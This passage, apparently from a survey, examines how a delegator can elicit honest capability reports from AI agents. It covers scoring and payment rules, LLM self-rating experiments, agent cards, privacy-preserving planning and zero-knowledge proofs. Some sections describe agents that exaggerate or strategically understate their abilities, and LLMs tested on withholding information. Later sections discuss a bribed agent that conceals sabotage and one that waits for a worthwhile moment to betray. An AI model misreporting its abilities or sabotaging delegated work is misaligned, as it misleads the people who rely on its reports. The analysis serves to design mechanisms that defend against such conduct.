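The agent's report q appears only in the last term, which is zero if q equals the true chance p and lowers the pay otherwise. The agent therefore earns the most by reporting honestly, whatever p is. With p = 0.6, an agent that reports 0.6 earns 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, and one that reports 0.9 earns 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67.

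A small lie lowers an agent's expected score only slightly, because the error is squared. Reporting 0.7 instead of an honest 0.6 lowers it from 0.76 to 0.75. Even that small penalty is enough to keep an agent honest if it cares only about its score, as a weather forecaster might, since a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

### When the agent wants the job

A bid affects who gets the work, which can give agents a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the delegator hires only agents that report at least a 0.7 chance of success, and the job brings a profit of 0.05 on top of the score. An agent whose true chance is 0.6 loses 0.01 in expected score by reporting 0.7 but gains 0.05 from the job, so it exaggerates. In general, an agent gains by exaggerating from p to q whenever it gets the job only by doing so and the profit from the job is greater than (q − p)².

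Even without other profit, the score makes the job attractive, because an agent that doesn't get the work has no result for the delegator to score and so earns nothing. If the agent must report 0.9 to win, it chooses between earning 0.67 and earning zero. Scaling up the score doesn't help, because multiplying it by 100 raises the penalty for lying to 9 but also raises what the agent earns from the job to 67.

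Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* that if attempting a task costs an agent nothing, any payment rule that never charges agents gives every agent a reason to claim it is certain to succeed. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which self-interested agents do best by telling the truth. Their standard tool for allocating tasks is the second-price auction, in which the agent that states the lowest cost gets the task and is paid the second-lowest stated cost. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid.

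The auction stops working once agents can fail, as an example from Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, shows. A film company needs some images rendered, which would be worth 300 to it, and three contractors offer to do the work:

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
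| 2 | 150 | 90% | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 100 |

Contractor 2 should get the job. In a simple extension of the second-price auction, each contractor states its cost and its chance of success, and the winner receives the expected value it promised minus what the next-best contractor would have added. If contractor 1 claims to be certain of success, it appears to add 300 − 100 = 200 and wins. It then receives 300 − 120 = 180 whether or not it succeeds, for work that costs it 100. The company pays 180 for a 50% chance of getting 300, so it loses 30 on average.

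Porter and colleagues fix this by basing payment on the actual outcome instead of the promised chance of success. If V is the value of the task and W is what the best alternative agent would have added, the winner receives V − W if it succeeds and pays W if it fails. Contractor 1 would now receive 180 half the time and pay 120 half the time, an average gain of 30. After its cost of 100, it would lose 70 on average, so it does better by telling the truth and not getting the job. An honest contractor 2 has a 90% chance of receiving 200 and a 10% chance of paying 100, which averages 170 and leaves a profit of 20 after its costs.

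For an agent with true chance p and cost c, the expected profit from winning is

p(V − W) − (1 − p)W − c = pV − c − W.

An agent's profit is the value it actually adds minus the value the best alternative would have added. The agent's own claims do not enter this calculation, and the profit is positive only if the agent is the best choice. If an agent wins a job only because it exaggerated its abilities, it loses money on that job.

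### Fines, linked tasks and honest mistakes

If the delegator uses this rule for the contract worth 10, it gets honest reports but none of the expected gain from using B. If the costs of 4 and 1 from the earlier example are what A and B themselves spend on the work, B adds 6 and the next-best option adds 5. B therefore receives 5 if it succeeds and pays 5 if it fails. Either way, the delegator ends up with 5, no more than it would have had without B. B bears all the risk and keeps the entire expected gain of 1.

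B also must risk 6, its fine plus its cost, to earn that average profit of 1. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the fines can be very large. An agent that can't pay them again has an incentive to lie. Suppose C succeeds half the time at a cost of 1 but claims 90%. It would win the task ahead of B, receive 4 if it succeeded and owe 6 if it failed. C would lose 2 on average if it paid the fine, but would make an average profit of 1 if it had no money for the delegator to collect. The delegator could demand a deposit before the work starts, though this would shut out honest agents with no funds. Porter and colleagues say that smaller payments are possible if the delegator can verify what the agent spent.

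Linked tasks create a harder problem. Suppose a contract needs both a translator and a checker, only one agent can do each job, and the delegator gets 10 only if both succeed. Without either agent the result is worth nothing, so each can claim to have added the full 10, and the delegator may have to pay nearly 20. Porter and colleagues prove that when the value of tasks depends on their combination, or when one task can't begin until another succeeds, no payment rule can guarantee all four of the following:

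- honesty is always an agent's best strategy;
- no honest agent expects to lose money;
- the delegator never loses money;
- the work always goes to the agents that add the most.

For tasks that must be done in order, the proposed rule is weaker and gives each agent a reason to be honest as long as the others are. Delegators often split a large job into steps that depend on one another, so this limit affects much of the work they would want to hand out.

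Payment rules also can't correct an honest mistake. In a later version of the film example, a contractor called PoorRender sincerely believes its images are good enough for the cinema, but the company disagrees. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore combine an agent's estimate of itself with other agents' estimates of it, for example in a weighted average. If B reports 90% and two earlier clients report 60% and 70%, equal weights give 73%. A delegator that has hired B ten times can also learn from one that has hired it fifty times.

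But those clients may have their own reasons to lie. Ramchurn and colleagues extend the outcome-based payments to cover everyone's reports and prove that honesty remains the best strategy. Their setting assumes that an agent gains nothing directly when someone else is given a task, so it would not cover a client that criticises B to keep B free for its own contracts. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) shows that payments of this kind can make honesty the best strategy only if the combined estimate changes linearly with each report, as a weighted average does.

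The calculation can also be slow. Ramchurn and colleagues used an exact method that assigned six tasks among 50 agents within minutes but took hours for eight tasks and 70 agents.

### Tests with language models

All these payment rules assume that an agent can estimate its own chances of success well. Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether the models' self-ratings help with routing, without giving the models any reason to lie.

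*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) uses a team of three agents that assess themselves before starting a task. All three are GPT-4, with one instructed to specialize in reasoning, one in retrieval and one in coding. The system assigns tasks in rotation, regardless of their content. The agent that receives a task rates its confidence, and the system takes a weighted average of this rating (0.6) and the agent's past success rate on that kind of task (0.4). If the result is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise, the other two agents assess themselves, and the one with the higher score takes over if that score is at least 0.5. If neither reaches 0.5, all three try the task and vote.

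If an agent's self-rating and its record differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the threshold by a fifth of the gap. An agent that rates itself at 0.8 but has succeeded only 20% of the time gets a combined score of 0.56, which would normally be enough. But the gap of 0.6 raises the threshold to 0.62, so the agent has to offer the task to the others.

On 700 tasks, the team got 82.4% right. A single GPT-4 agent got 65.3%, a team using the AutoGen framework got 73.7%, and three agents that all attempted every task and voted got 77.1%. Without the spoken ratings, the team's score was 4.3 points lower, at 78.1%. When the agents kept their ratings but stopped updating their records, the score was 3.2 points lower than the full team's, so both sources of information seem to help.

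These results call for caution, partly because Wang and Shu built the benchmark themselves, using GPT-4 to write the tasks and two people to check them. They report that their agents made 1,382 calls to the model, fewer than AutoGen's 1,456. But 700 self-ratings, 700 attempts and at least two more ratings for each of the 218 tasks that agents passed on come to at least 1,836. They also claim a lead of about 13 points over AutoGen on tasks that need several skills, but their other figures imply a lead of about three.

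The experiment also lacked most of the conditions that make self-reports attractive. The three agents shared one underlying model, and Wang and Shu did not vary the agents' workload or give them private data, so the agents had little to report that an observer could not have known.

*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) came closer to a real auction. Its system splits a question into at most four steps and asks each candidate model to rate its confidence that it can do each step. It then corrects these ratings using the model's past results on similar questions. If a model has been right only 60% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the system treats its next rating of 90% as roughly 60%. Each step goes to the model with the highest bid, which is the corrected confidence, with differences near the top compressed, minus a penalty for cost and slowness.

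Zhou and colleagues ran the auction with and without the correction, using a pair of models for each test:

| Test | Best single model | Auction with raw ratings | Auction with corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
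| SPIQA (figures and tables in research papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw ratings, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests. The models were overconfident, and an auction tends to pick whichever bidder overestimates itself the most. With corrected ratings, it did better on all five.

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead there is about one problem. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised accuracy to 70.0% without an auction. The 71.9% result also includes 1.2 points from showing the system the correct answers after each auction, which a delegator usually couldn't do. Without that help, the auction added about 0.7 points.

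The largest gain was on SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. One was better at finding the right figure and won 81.1% of those steps, while the other was better at reasoning about the figure and won many of the harder reasoning steps. The correction had also learned from other SPIQA questions. On SciCode, the gain was only 0.2 points, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this was because the correction had learned from competitive programming instead of scientific code. So the self-reports were most useful where the system also had relevant past results to correct them with, and a newcomer like C would have none.

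The auction requires one extra query per candidate for each step, so a task with four steps and ten candidates would take 40 queries before any work began. Because nobody paid the models, the experiment did not test whether agents would bid honestly when their income depended on winning.

*IEMAS* (2026) relies even less on what agents report about their abilities. Clients and agents submit prices in an auction, but before matching them, the platform uses its own model to predict each agent's cost, speed and performance. This keeps Hayek's prices but replaces agents' claims about quality with an estimate based on observation.

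### Revealing just enough

An agent competing for work may gain by understating its abilities as well as by exaggerating them. *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) studies a network in which each agent tells its neighbours how good it is at various tasks. When a task arrives, every suitable agent has one vote, which it can keep or pass to a neighbour it believes is better. Votes travel along chains of neighbours, and the agent at the end of the chain with the most votes does the work.

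The agents whose votes decided the outcome share the payment. Each receives a basic fee plus the difference between its declared ability and that of the previous agent in the chain, multiplied by a scaling factor. An agent that passes its vote to a neighbour may declare a higher ability than its own, up to the level the neighbour has reported to it, because the neighbour can do the work.

Suppose an expert with an ability of 0.9 has a neighbour with an ability of 0.5. If the expert reveals the full 0.9, the neighbour can pass its vote to the expert and declare 0.9 too, and the expert earns only the basic fee. If the expert reveals only 0.51, the neighbour still passes on its vote, since 0.51 is better than 0.5, but it can declare only 0.51. The expert then declares its true 0.9 when the system works out the payments, and earns the difference of 0.39 on top of the fee. If the expert tells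 the neighbour 0.45, the neighbour keeps its vote, and the expert might lose the job.

The best strategy is therefore to reveal just enough to win the neighbour's vote. In one of Kesari and Kesari's simulations, an agent that claimed an ability of 0.6 got two votes and earned nothing. At 0.7 it got four votes and earned 0.2. At 0.8 it got nine votes but earned only 0.1, because it had given away more than it needed to.

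A delegator can therefore receive reports that look honest but are systematically too low. In this system the user still gets the expert's full ability, but the neighbours' models of that ability stay wrong for as long as the expert benefits from the error. A record of results could correct those models if the neighbours could see how well the expert did the work.

Kesari and Kesari also gave six language models the rules of the system and compared their choices with the best strategy. GPT-5-mini handled its vote in line with that strategy 81% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% of the time, while the three weakest models did so 46% to 47% of the time. GPT-5-mini and the two Gemini models also revealed more than they needed to in some set-ups. Newer models have since replaced all six, and more capable ones may be better at holding back. The models' instructions explained how payments worked,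 so the test shows how well they could follow such incentives, not whether agents in ordinary use withhold information this way.

When Kesari and Kesari tested the network on real benchmark questions, they estimated each agent's abilities from its results on 30% of the questions instead of asking the models to rate themselves. They used the remaining questions for the test. The network beat the best single agent by 1.9 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 8.3 points on a collection of questions from 15 fields. With estimates based on only 10% of the questions, the lead on the 15-field collection fell to 4.6 points.

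## The view that agents can cooperate with their internals closed

A delegator can use a delegate's bid or record of results without seeing how the delegate works. The view in this section goes further and holds that what an agent offers can be described separately from how the agent does it, and that other agents need only the description.

Software engineers have relied on this separation for decades. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should divide a program into modules, each of which hides a design decision from the others. For example, if other modules rely on a sorting module only to return lists in order, its programmer can switch to a faster method without telling anyone, and the other modules will keep working.

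The argument is stronger when agents have different owners. B's owner may have spent years collecting old contract disputes, and a client that received all of them would no longer need B. If B had to disclose the collection to get work, B might leave the market, and the delegator would lose its best option for the contract.

Wen, Li and Wu (2026), in *Capability Internet*, propose building the separation into a network. One record describes an operation by its inputs, results and required conditions. A separate record for each live provider gives its address, current state and observed quality. In their example, a coordinator fighting a wildfire needs a service that finds the edge of the fire in a satellite image. If one provider drops out, the coordinator can switch to another that matches the same description and keep the work already finished. Wen and colleagues set out a plan for testing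 the design but report no results.

### Agent cards and opaque execution

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol already puts much of this into practice. Google first released it in 2025 as an open standard for messages between agents from different developers. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can find one another, agree on formats and work on tasks without access to each other's internal state, an approach called opaque execution. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, a client gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

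The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists the main parts of an agent card, which B might fill in as follows:

| Part of the card | What B might publish |
|---|---|
| Identity | B's name, a short description and its owner |
| Address | Where to send tasks |
| Protocol features | Whether B can send partial results while it works |
| Authentication | How a client must identify itself |
| Skills | "Contract review: accepts a PDF, returns a list of errors", with a sample request |

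A delegator can fetch the card from a standard address on the owner's website or find it in a registry. If the skill fits, the delegator sends the contract, follows the task as its state changes from submitted to working to completed, and receives the list of errors. B does not share its database or instructions.

The A2A Project describes the card as the agent's description of itself, so it may be exaggerated, like any self-report. The owner can sign the card, and Google Cloud's reference for an earlier version includes a field for signatures. A signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its claims are accurate. The standard fields also include no success rate, price or current workload. A delegator can use cards to draw up a shortlist, but it needs records or bids to choose from it.

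A version number could help with unannounced updates that make old records misleading. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a reference for a shorter form of the card, requires one. If B's number changes, the delegator can give B's earlier results less weight. But the owner decides when to change the number and could replace the model without doing so.

The A2A Project warns that even an agent's card may describe sensitive internal skills or give the addresses of restricted agents, and it recommends access controls for cards that do. A registry can also show the public a short card and give known partners a longer one.

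### Brokers and matchmakers

The question of who should see such descriptions is older than language models. In *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (1997), Keith Decker, Katia Sycara and Mike Williamson studied programs that connect agents that want a service with agents that provide one. They sorted these middle-agents by who initially knows the providers' capabilities and who knows the requesters' preferences. Three of their types show the range:

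| Middle-agent | Who knows the capabilities | Who knows the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker | Provider, middle-agent and requester | Requester only |
| Blackboard | Provider only | Requester, middle-agent and provider |
| Broker | Provider and middle-agent | Requester and middle-agent |

An A2A registry is a matchmaker that gives the client B's card, and the client then contacts B directly. A blackboard displays requests, and providers choose among them without advertising their capabilities, much as agents choose among announcements in Smith's Contract Net. A broker takes the contract from the client, passes it to B and returns the result, so the client doesn't need to know that B exists.

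A broker gives clients and providers the most privacy from each other, but it needs a capability model of every provider and learns what every client wants. Decker and colleagues found that systems with brokers were more vulnerable to some failures but coped faster when providers came and went quickly.

### A delivery by two carriers

Cards and brokers keep B's database out of the messages, but a client might still infer some of it from what B sends. Researchers in privacy-preserving multi-agent planning have defined exactly what such an observer can deduce. They study agents that build a joint plan for a shared goal. Applying their results to delegation, where one agent chooses among candidates, is an extension, but a natural one, because each agent in a joint plan also relies on the others to do their parts.

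In a delivery example adapted from *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017), a factory needs a package that is in a depot belonging to a carrier called North. The factory is in an area served only by another carrier, South. Both carriers can reach a shared storage building. They are competitors, so neither wants the other to know its depots, routes or trucks.

Planners describe an action by its conditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. In this example, the only public facts are whether the package is in the storage building and whether it is at the factory. Driving and loading at a depot change only private facts, so they are private actions. The public projection of an action is what remains when its owner removes every private condition and effect:

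| Action | Full description | Public projection |
|---|---|---|
| North unloads | Needs a North truck at the storage building with the package in it. Afterwards the package is in storage and the truck is empty. | No conditions. Afterwards the package is in storage. |
| South collects | Needs the package in storage and a South truck there. Afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer in storage. | Needs the package in storage. Afterwards it is no longer there. |
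| South delivers | Needs a South truck at the factory with the package in it. Afterwards the package is at the factory and the truck is empty. | No conditions. Afterwards the package is at the factory. |

The carriers send each other the information in the right-hand column. The public plan is for North to unload the package and for South to collect and deliver it. Each carrier then adds its own private steps. North, for instance, sends a truck to the depot, loads the package and drives to the storage building.

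The projections alone can be too optimistic. South's delivery has no public conditions, so a planner that used only the right-hand column might tell South to deliver before it had collected anything. South can prevent this by publishing an artificial fact, say S1, that collecting makes true and delivering requires. The other agents then know that one action depends on the other, but not why.

*Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (Lev Lehman, Shani and Stern, 2021) tested how few of their private dependencies agents need to reveal. The agents published one dependency at a time, starting with the most useful (for example, the one that made the most new public actions possible), and tried to find a plan after each round. On many standard test problems, they found a plan after revealing only a small fraction of their dependencies.

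A public projection is more exact than an agent card because it specifies when an action is available and what it changes. But it isn't a full capability model, because these planners assume that every action succeeds if its conditions hold. A delegator also needs to know how often North's trucks break down.

### Weak and strong privacy

A planning method is weakly private if agents never send the names or values of their private facts, or the names of their private actions. It is strongly private if no agent, or group of agents pooling their knowledge, can deduce anything beyond what follows from the public projections, their own private information and the public part of the final plan.

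Strong privacy still allows some deductions. If North unloads a package in the final plan, everyone can conclude that North has at least one truck. No planning method could prevent that without hiding the plan from the agents that have to carry it out.

Weak privacy allows far more disclosure. *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* (Beimel and Brafman, 2018) describes agents that share complete models of themselves but replace every private name with a random string. This counts as weakly private, even though the other agents receive a model with exactly the same structure as the real one.

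Suppose North has two trucks, and each can be at any of three depots or the storage building. That gives eight facts about positions, which North sends as eight random strings. Each drive makes one fact about a truck false and another fact about the same truck true. If South links the strings that replace each other, they fall into two groups of four. South then knows that North has two trucks and that each can reach four places. It also knows which places have direct routes between them, and with a road map it may be able to identify the depots.

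Beimel and Brafman give a commercial example. A manufacturer that expects its suppliers to serve nobody else would learn from a supplier's renamed model that the supplier has other customers, though not their names.

### Secure-MAFS and leakage functions

Agents can avoid sending complete models by searching for a plan together. In multi-agent forward search (MAFS), which Raz Nissim and Ronen Brafman published in 2014, each agent simulates its own actions. After each public action, it sends the others the resulting state, with a number in place of its own private facts. If North's first truck can unload the package, North sends "package in storage, North 17". Only North knows what 17 stands for. South continues from that state and might send back "package collected, North 17, South 4".

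South can learn from the numbers that North has more than one way to do the job, even though it can't decode them. North's second truck could also bring the package, which would leave North's trucks in different places. North would then send "package in storage, North 18" as well, and South would see two numbers for the same result.

Secure-MAFS, which Brafman introduced in 2015, prevents this by never letting an agent send two states that differ only in its own private part. North instead records the second possibility under 17, and when South returns a state marked North 17, North considers both trucks. If South's reply arrives before North has found the second possibility, North has to reconsider the reply later, or it could miss a plan that only the second truck can carry out.

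To state what Secure-MAFS can still reveal, Beimel and Brafman use a leakage function. This function, β, takes the whole problem, including everyone's private facts, and returns the information that the method might give away. Let x and y be two versions of the problem that are identical in everything a group of agents T knows at the start. The guarantee is that

if β(x) = β(y), then view(x) = view(y),

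where the view is the group's own information plus every message sent during planning. The messages therefore can't help the group tell the two versions apart.

Beimel and Brafman prove that this holds exactly when a simulator, a program that receives only the group's own information and the output of β, can reproduce every message. If it can, the real messages cannot have contained any information beyond those inputs.

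For Secure-MAFS, β returns a tree of all sequences of public actions the agents could carry out, with the public state after each action. Whether this tree reveals the size of North's fleet depends on the problem. If one truck can make any number of trips, the tree is the same for one truck as for two, so South gets identical messages. But if there are two packages, and each truck can carry one package and has fuel for one trip, North can unload twice only if it has two trucks. The tree then differs, and South may be able to work out how many trucks North has.

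This guarantee is stronger than weak privacy but weaker than strong privacy. It also assumes that the agents are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the rules but try to learn whatever they can from the messages. The order in which agents explore possible states must also depend only on public information, so they cannot use shortcuts based on private facts. Beimel and Brafman say they prove that the method always finds a plan if one exists, but their argument is informal.

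### Privacy, completeness and efficiency

Researchers have proved that Secure-MAFS is strongly private for only a few kinds of problem. Lev Lehman and colleagues list logistics, satellites and planetary rovers, and the proof applies only when every action has the same cost and the search ignores private facts when choosing what to try next. The other planners they describe as strongly private are either inefficient or incomplete, meaning they can miss a plan that exists.

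*Differentially Private Multi-Agent Planning for Logistic-like Problems* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2017 Jan Tožička, Michal Štolba and Antonín Komenda found it hard to achieve strong privacy, completeness and efficiency together for a wide class of planning methods.

One reason for the difficulty is that the choice of plan can reveal what an agent can't do. Suppose two storage buildings, East and West, are available, and the planner checks plans in alphabetical order and stops at the first that works. If it returns a plan that uses West, South learns that no plan through East works. If South knows that it could have collected the package from East, it can conclude that North couldn't get the package there. The planner could hide this by working out every possible plan and picking one at random, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Ignoring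 some plans would save time, but the planner might miss the only one that works.

Agents could also use general cryptographic methods, known since the 1980s, that let several parties compute a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. Beimel and Brafman say that these methods give precise guarantees but that even the most efficient versions are too slow for realistic planning problems.

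Ye and colleagues claim to achieve all three goals in problems like the delivery example by using differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to what agents report. In their military example, each unit adds noise to the numbers of bases and routes in its area and disguises the lengths of its routes. A parameter ε limits how much a report can reveal. If two sets of private data differ by one record, the probability of any report under one set is at most e^ε times its probability under the other.

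This limit still lets an observer learn something, so it is weaker than Beimel and Brafman's strong privacy. Suppose an observer thinks a unit is equally likely to have five bases or six. One report can raise the probability of either number from 50% to at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1, or 73% when ε = 1. The losses add up, so ten reports at 0.1 can reveal as much as one report at 1. Ye and colleagues therefore give agents a fixed privacy budget, which also limits how many messages they can send. This eases the conflict between the three goals by accepting a small, measured loss of privacy.

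Other researchers measure the loss directly as the difference between an observer's uncertainty before and after planning. If South first thinks that North is equally likely to have one, two, three or four trucks, its uncertainty is 2 bits. If the messages let South rule out one and two, 1 bit remains, so planning has revealed 1 bit. Many owners may find that loss acceptable in exchange for a plan the same day.

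### Proving a capability without revealing its basis

A delegator can know some capabilities completely while their basis stays secret. The clearest example is a signing key, a secret number that an agent uses to sign messages. A delegator with the matching public key can send the agent a random message and check the signature that comes back. An agent with the key will succeed every time with very little computation, so the delegator's model of this capability is essentially perfect. But if the signature scheme is secure, even an observer who has collected millions of the agent's signatures can't forge one for a new message.

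An agent can also prove that it has a key without signing anything. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a method for this in 1989. In an example with small numbers, the agent's secret key is x = 7, and it has published y = 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. All calculations with powers below use only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The agent picks a random number r, say 5, and sends t = 2^5 = 32, which becomes 9.
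2. The delegator replies with a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The agent computes s = r + cx = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4.
4. The delegator checks that 2^s equals t × y^c. Both come to 16, so the agent passes.

The test is convincing because an agent that could answer two different challenges for the same t could work out x. Here the answer to challenge 3 is 4 and the answer to challenge 5 is 7. The challenges differ by 2 and the answers by 3, so 2x must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, which gives x = 7. An agent that doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one of the 11 challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible and no known method lets an ordinary computer find x from y.

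The delegator learns nothing about x because it could have written the exchange itself. It could pick c = 3 and s = 4 first and then calculate that t must be 9. An invented exchange looks just like a real one if the delegator picks its challenges at random. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced proofs with this property in 1985 and called them zero-knowledge proofs. The same reasoning applies to Beimel and Brafman's simulator, since an observer can't learn anything from messages it could have produced alone.

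An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key from the public key. The test shows only that the agent has access to the secret key, since an agent could pass by forwarding each challenge to a partner who holds it.

A capability can stay closed in this way if the delegator can check the results and the results don't help anyone reproduce the capability. Decrypting messages meets both conditions. Answering questions from a database does not, because each answer reveals part of the database. If it has 1,000 entries and each query returns one, a client can copy it with 1,000 queries. The carriers fall in between, because their deliveries gradually reveal which places they serve but not what they pay their drivers.

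Checking contracts meets neither condition. A client may not discover for years that B missed an error. If B flags a clause because a court has rejected similar wording, the client can flag such clauses itself next time. Later experiments have measured how much language-model agents reveal through their work.

B could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that each answer came from that program without revealing the program itself. The client would then know that B's record still applied to the agent it was hiring. The proofs would not show that the answers were right, and for a large language model, generating a proof would take far more computation than generating the answer.

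### Incompetence or malice

Tomašev and colleagues object that when agents are opaque, a delegator can't easily tell incompetence from malice. Suppose B fails to flag a clause that lets the supplier raise its prices at will. B may have misread the clause, or the supplier may have paid B to keep quiet. B's card and the list of errors it returns would look the same in both cases. The privacy guarantees for planning don't help, because they assume every agent follows the rules.

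A bribed agent can cost the client more than an incompetent one, even if both miss the same share of errors. Suppose half of all errors in contracts favour the supplier and cost the client 10 each if missed, while the rest cost 1 each. An incompetent agent that misses 30% of each kind costs the client an average of 0.3 × 5.5 = 1.65 per error. A bribed agent that misses 60% of the errors that favour the supplier and none of the others also misses 30% overall, but it costs the client an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 per error.

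A delegator can look for this pattern without inspecting the agent's internals. It could plant 20 known errors in test contracts, ten that favour the supplier and ten that don't. The bribed agent would miss about six of the ten that favour the supplier and find all the others. The incompetent agent has about a 5% chance of missing six or more that favour the supplier and only about a 3% chance of finding all ten of the others, so it would do both about once in 750 tests. But the test fails if B can recognise planted errors, or if it works honestly until it gets a contract that makes betraying the delegator worthwhile.

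Outcome-based payment can discourage sabotage because it penalises failure whatever the cause. Under the rule of Porter and colleagues, B makes an average profit of 1 from honest work on the contract worth 10. If B took a bribe and skipped the work, it would give up that profit and pay the fine of 5, so only a bribe above 6 would tempt it. A supplier that stands to gain thousands from the clause could easily offer more, and the delegator would have to raise the fine to match.

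Full access to B's internals would settle the matter only if the delegator could interpret what it found. A message from the supplier would be easy to recognise in B's files, but a slight bias in a neural network's weights could be very hard to find. B could instead open its files to an independent auditor, who would tell the client only whether there were signs of outside payment or instructions. The client would then have to trust the auditor, and B would have to trust the auditor with its database.

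## The view that a complete capability model exposes what the agent knows

The privacy guarantees for joint planning cover the messages agents exchange while planning, but not what a client can learn from the tasks an agent chooses and how often it succeeds. The view in this section is that an agent can't let others predict its performance on every task and also keep its knowledge of the world private.

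The main support for this view is a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, ICML 2025). It shows that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves by offering it certain goals and watching what it chooses. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI system can become generally capable without learning a world model. They did not discuss delegation, so applying the theorem to a delegator's capability model takes an extra step.

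### States, goals and failure rates

In the theorem, an environment consists of states, available actions and transition probabilities. For each state s, action a and next state s′, the transition probability P is the chance that doing a in s leads to s′.

Suppose the factory in the delivery example regularly hires North, the carrier that wants to hide its depots and routes. North's trucks can reach the storage building by a mountain road. On 30% of trips the truck arrives by evening, on 40% snow turns it back, and on 30% it gets stuck. Here s is "truck at the depot", a is "take the mountain road", s′ is "truck at the storage building by evening", and P is 0.3. North learned these figures over years of driving, and the factory could use them to decide whether to run its own trucks.

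The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either with the next action or eventually. Longer goals consist of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and a goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by achieving any one of them.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. A low success rate on a nearly impossible goal therefore doesn't count against the agent.

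Richens and colleagues also assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state of the environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

### Reading a probability from choices

To find P, the factory offers North a goal with two options, each covering ten trips on the mountain road. North achieves one option if at most k of the trips reach the storage building by evening, and the other if more than k do. The options begin with different actions, such as filling in a green form or a red one, so the factory can see which of them North is pursuing. A capable agent picks the option that is more likely to succeed:

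| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | North's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

North switches at k = 3. A perfect agent would switch there only if P were between about 26% and 36%, so the factory knows roughly how often the road is passable, although North has never told it a number. The factory didn't need to see any trips, because only the first action matters. Trying every value of k takes up to ten questions, but starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes at most four.

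These goals are more complicated than they look, since "at most 3 of ten trips" covers 176 different sequences of arrivals and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses options that each contain only one sequence, such as a run of arrivals or failures. North would choose three failures in a row (0.7³ = 34%) over a single arrival (30%), but would choose the single arrival over four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices alone put P between about 28% and 32%.

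### How large the error can be

Real agents sometimes choose the worse option. With a failure rate of 0.5, North could pick an option half as likely to succeed as the other. It could then choose either option at k = 2 and k = 3 in the table, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P always satisfies

|error| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

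The proof uses the point k* at which the agent switches. An agent with failure rate δ picks an option only if that option's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the other's. The chance of k* or more arrivals in N trips is therefore at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so is the chance of k* or fewer. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its average, then puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of arrivals, NP. Dividing by N turns this distance into an error in the probability. Each trip uses two sub-goals and the form uses one, so N is (n − 1)/2, which gives the bound.

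For P = 0.5 and n = 51 (25 trips), the bound is 0.10 if the agent never chooses wrongly and 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. Even very poor agents reveal the probability if the goals are long enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.99 would reveal it to within 0.10 if it could keep to that rate on goals with 5,001 sub-goals.

Rare events are harder to find. Suppose an avalanche destroys a truck on one trip in a hundred. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability itself. North would make the same choices over 25 trips for any probability from zero to about 2.7%, so the factory couldn't tell whether avalanches happened at all. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the probability would take 19,801 sub-goals. The runs that Cifuentes uses would work better, because a single avalanche is about as likely as 458 trips in a row without one, but the factory would still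 need a carrier that judged runs of that length well.

### The experiment

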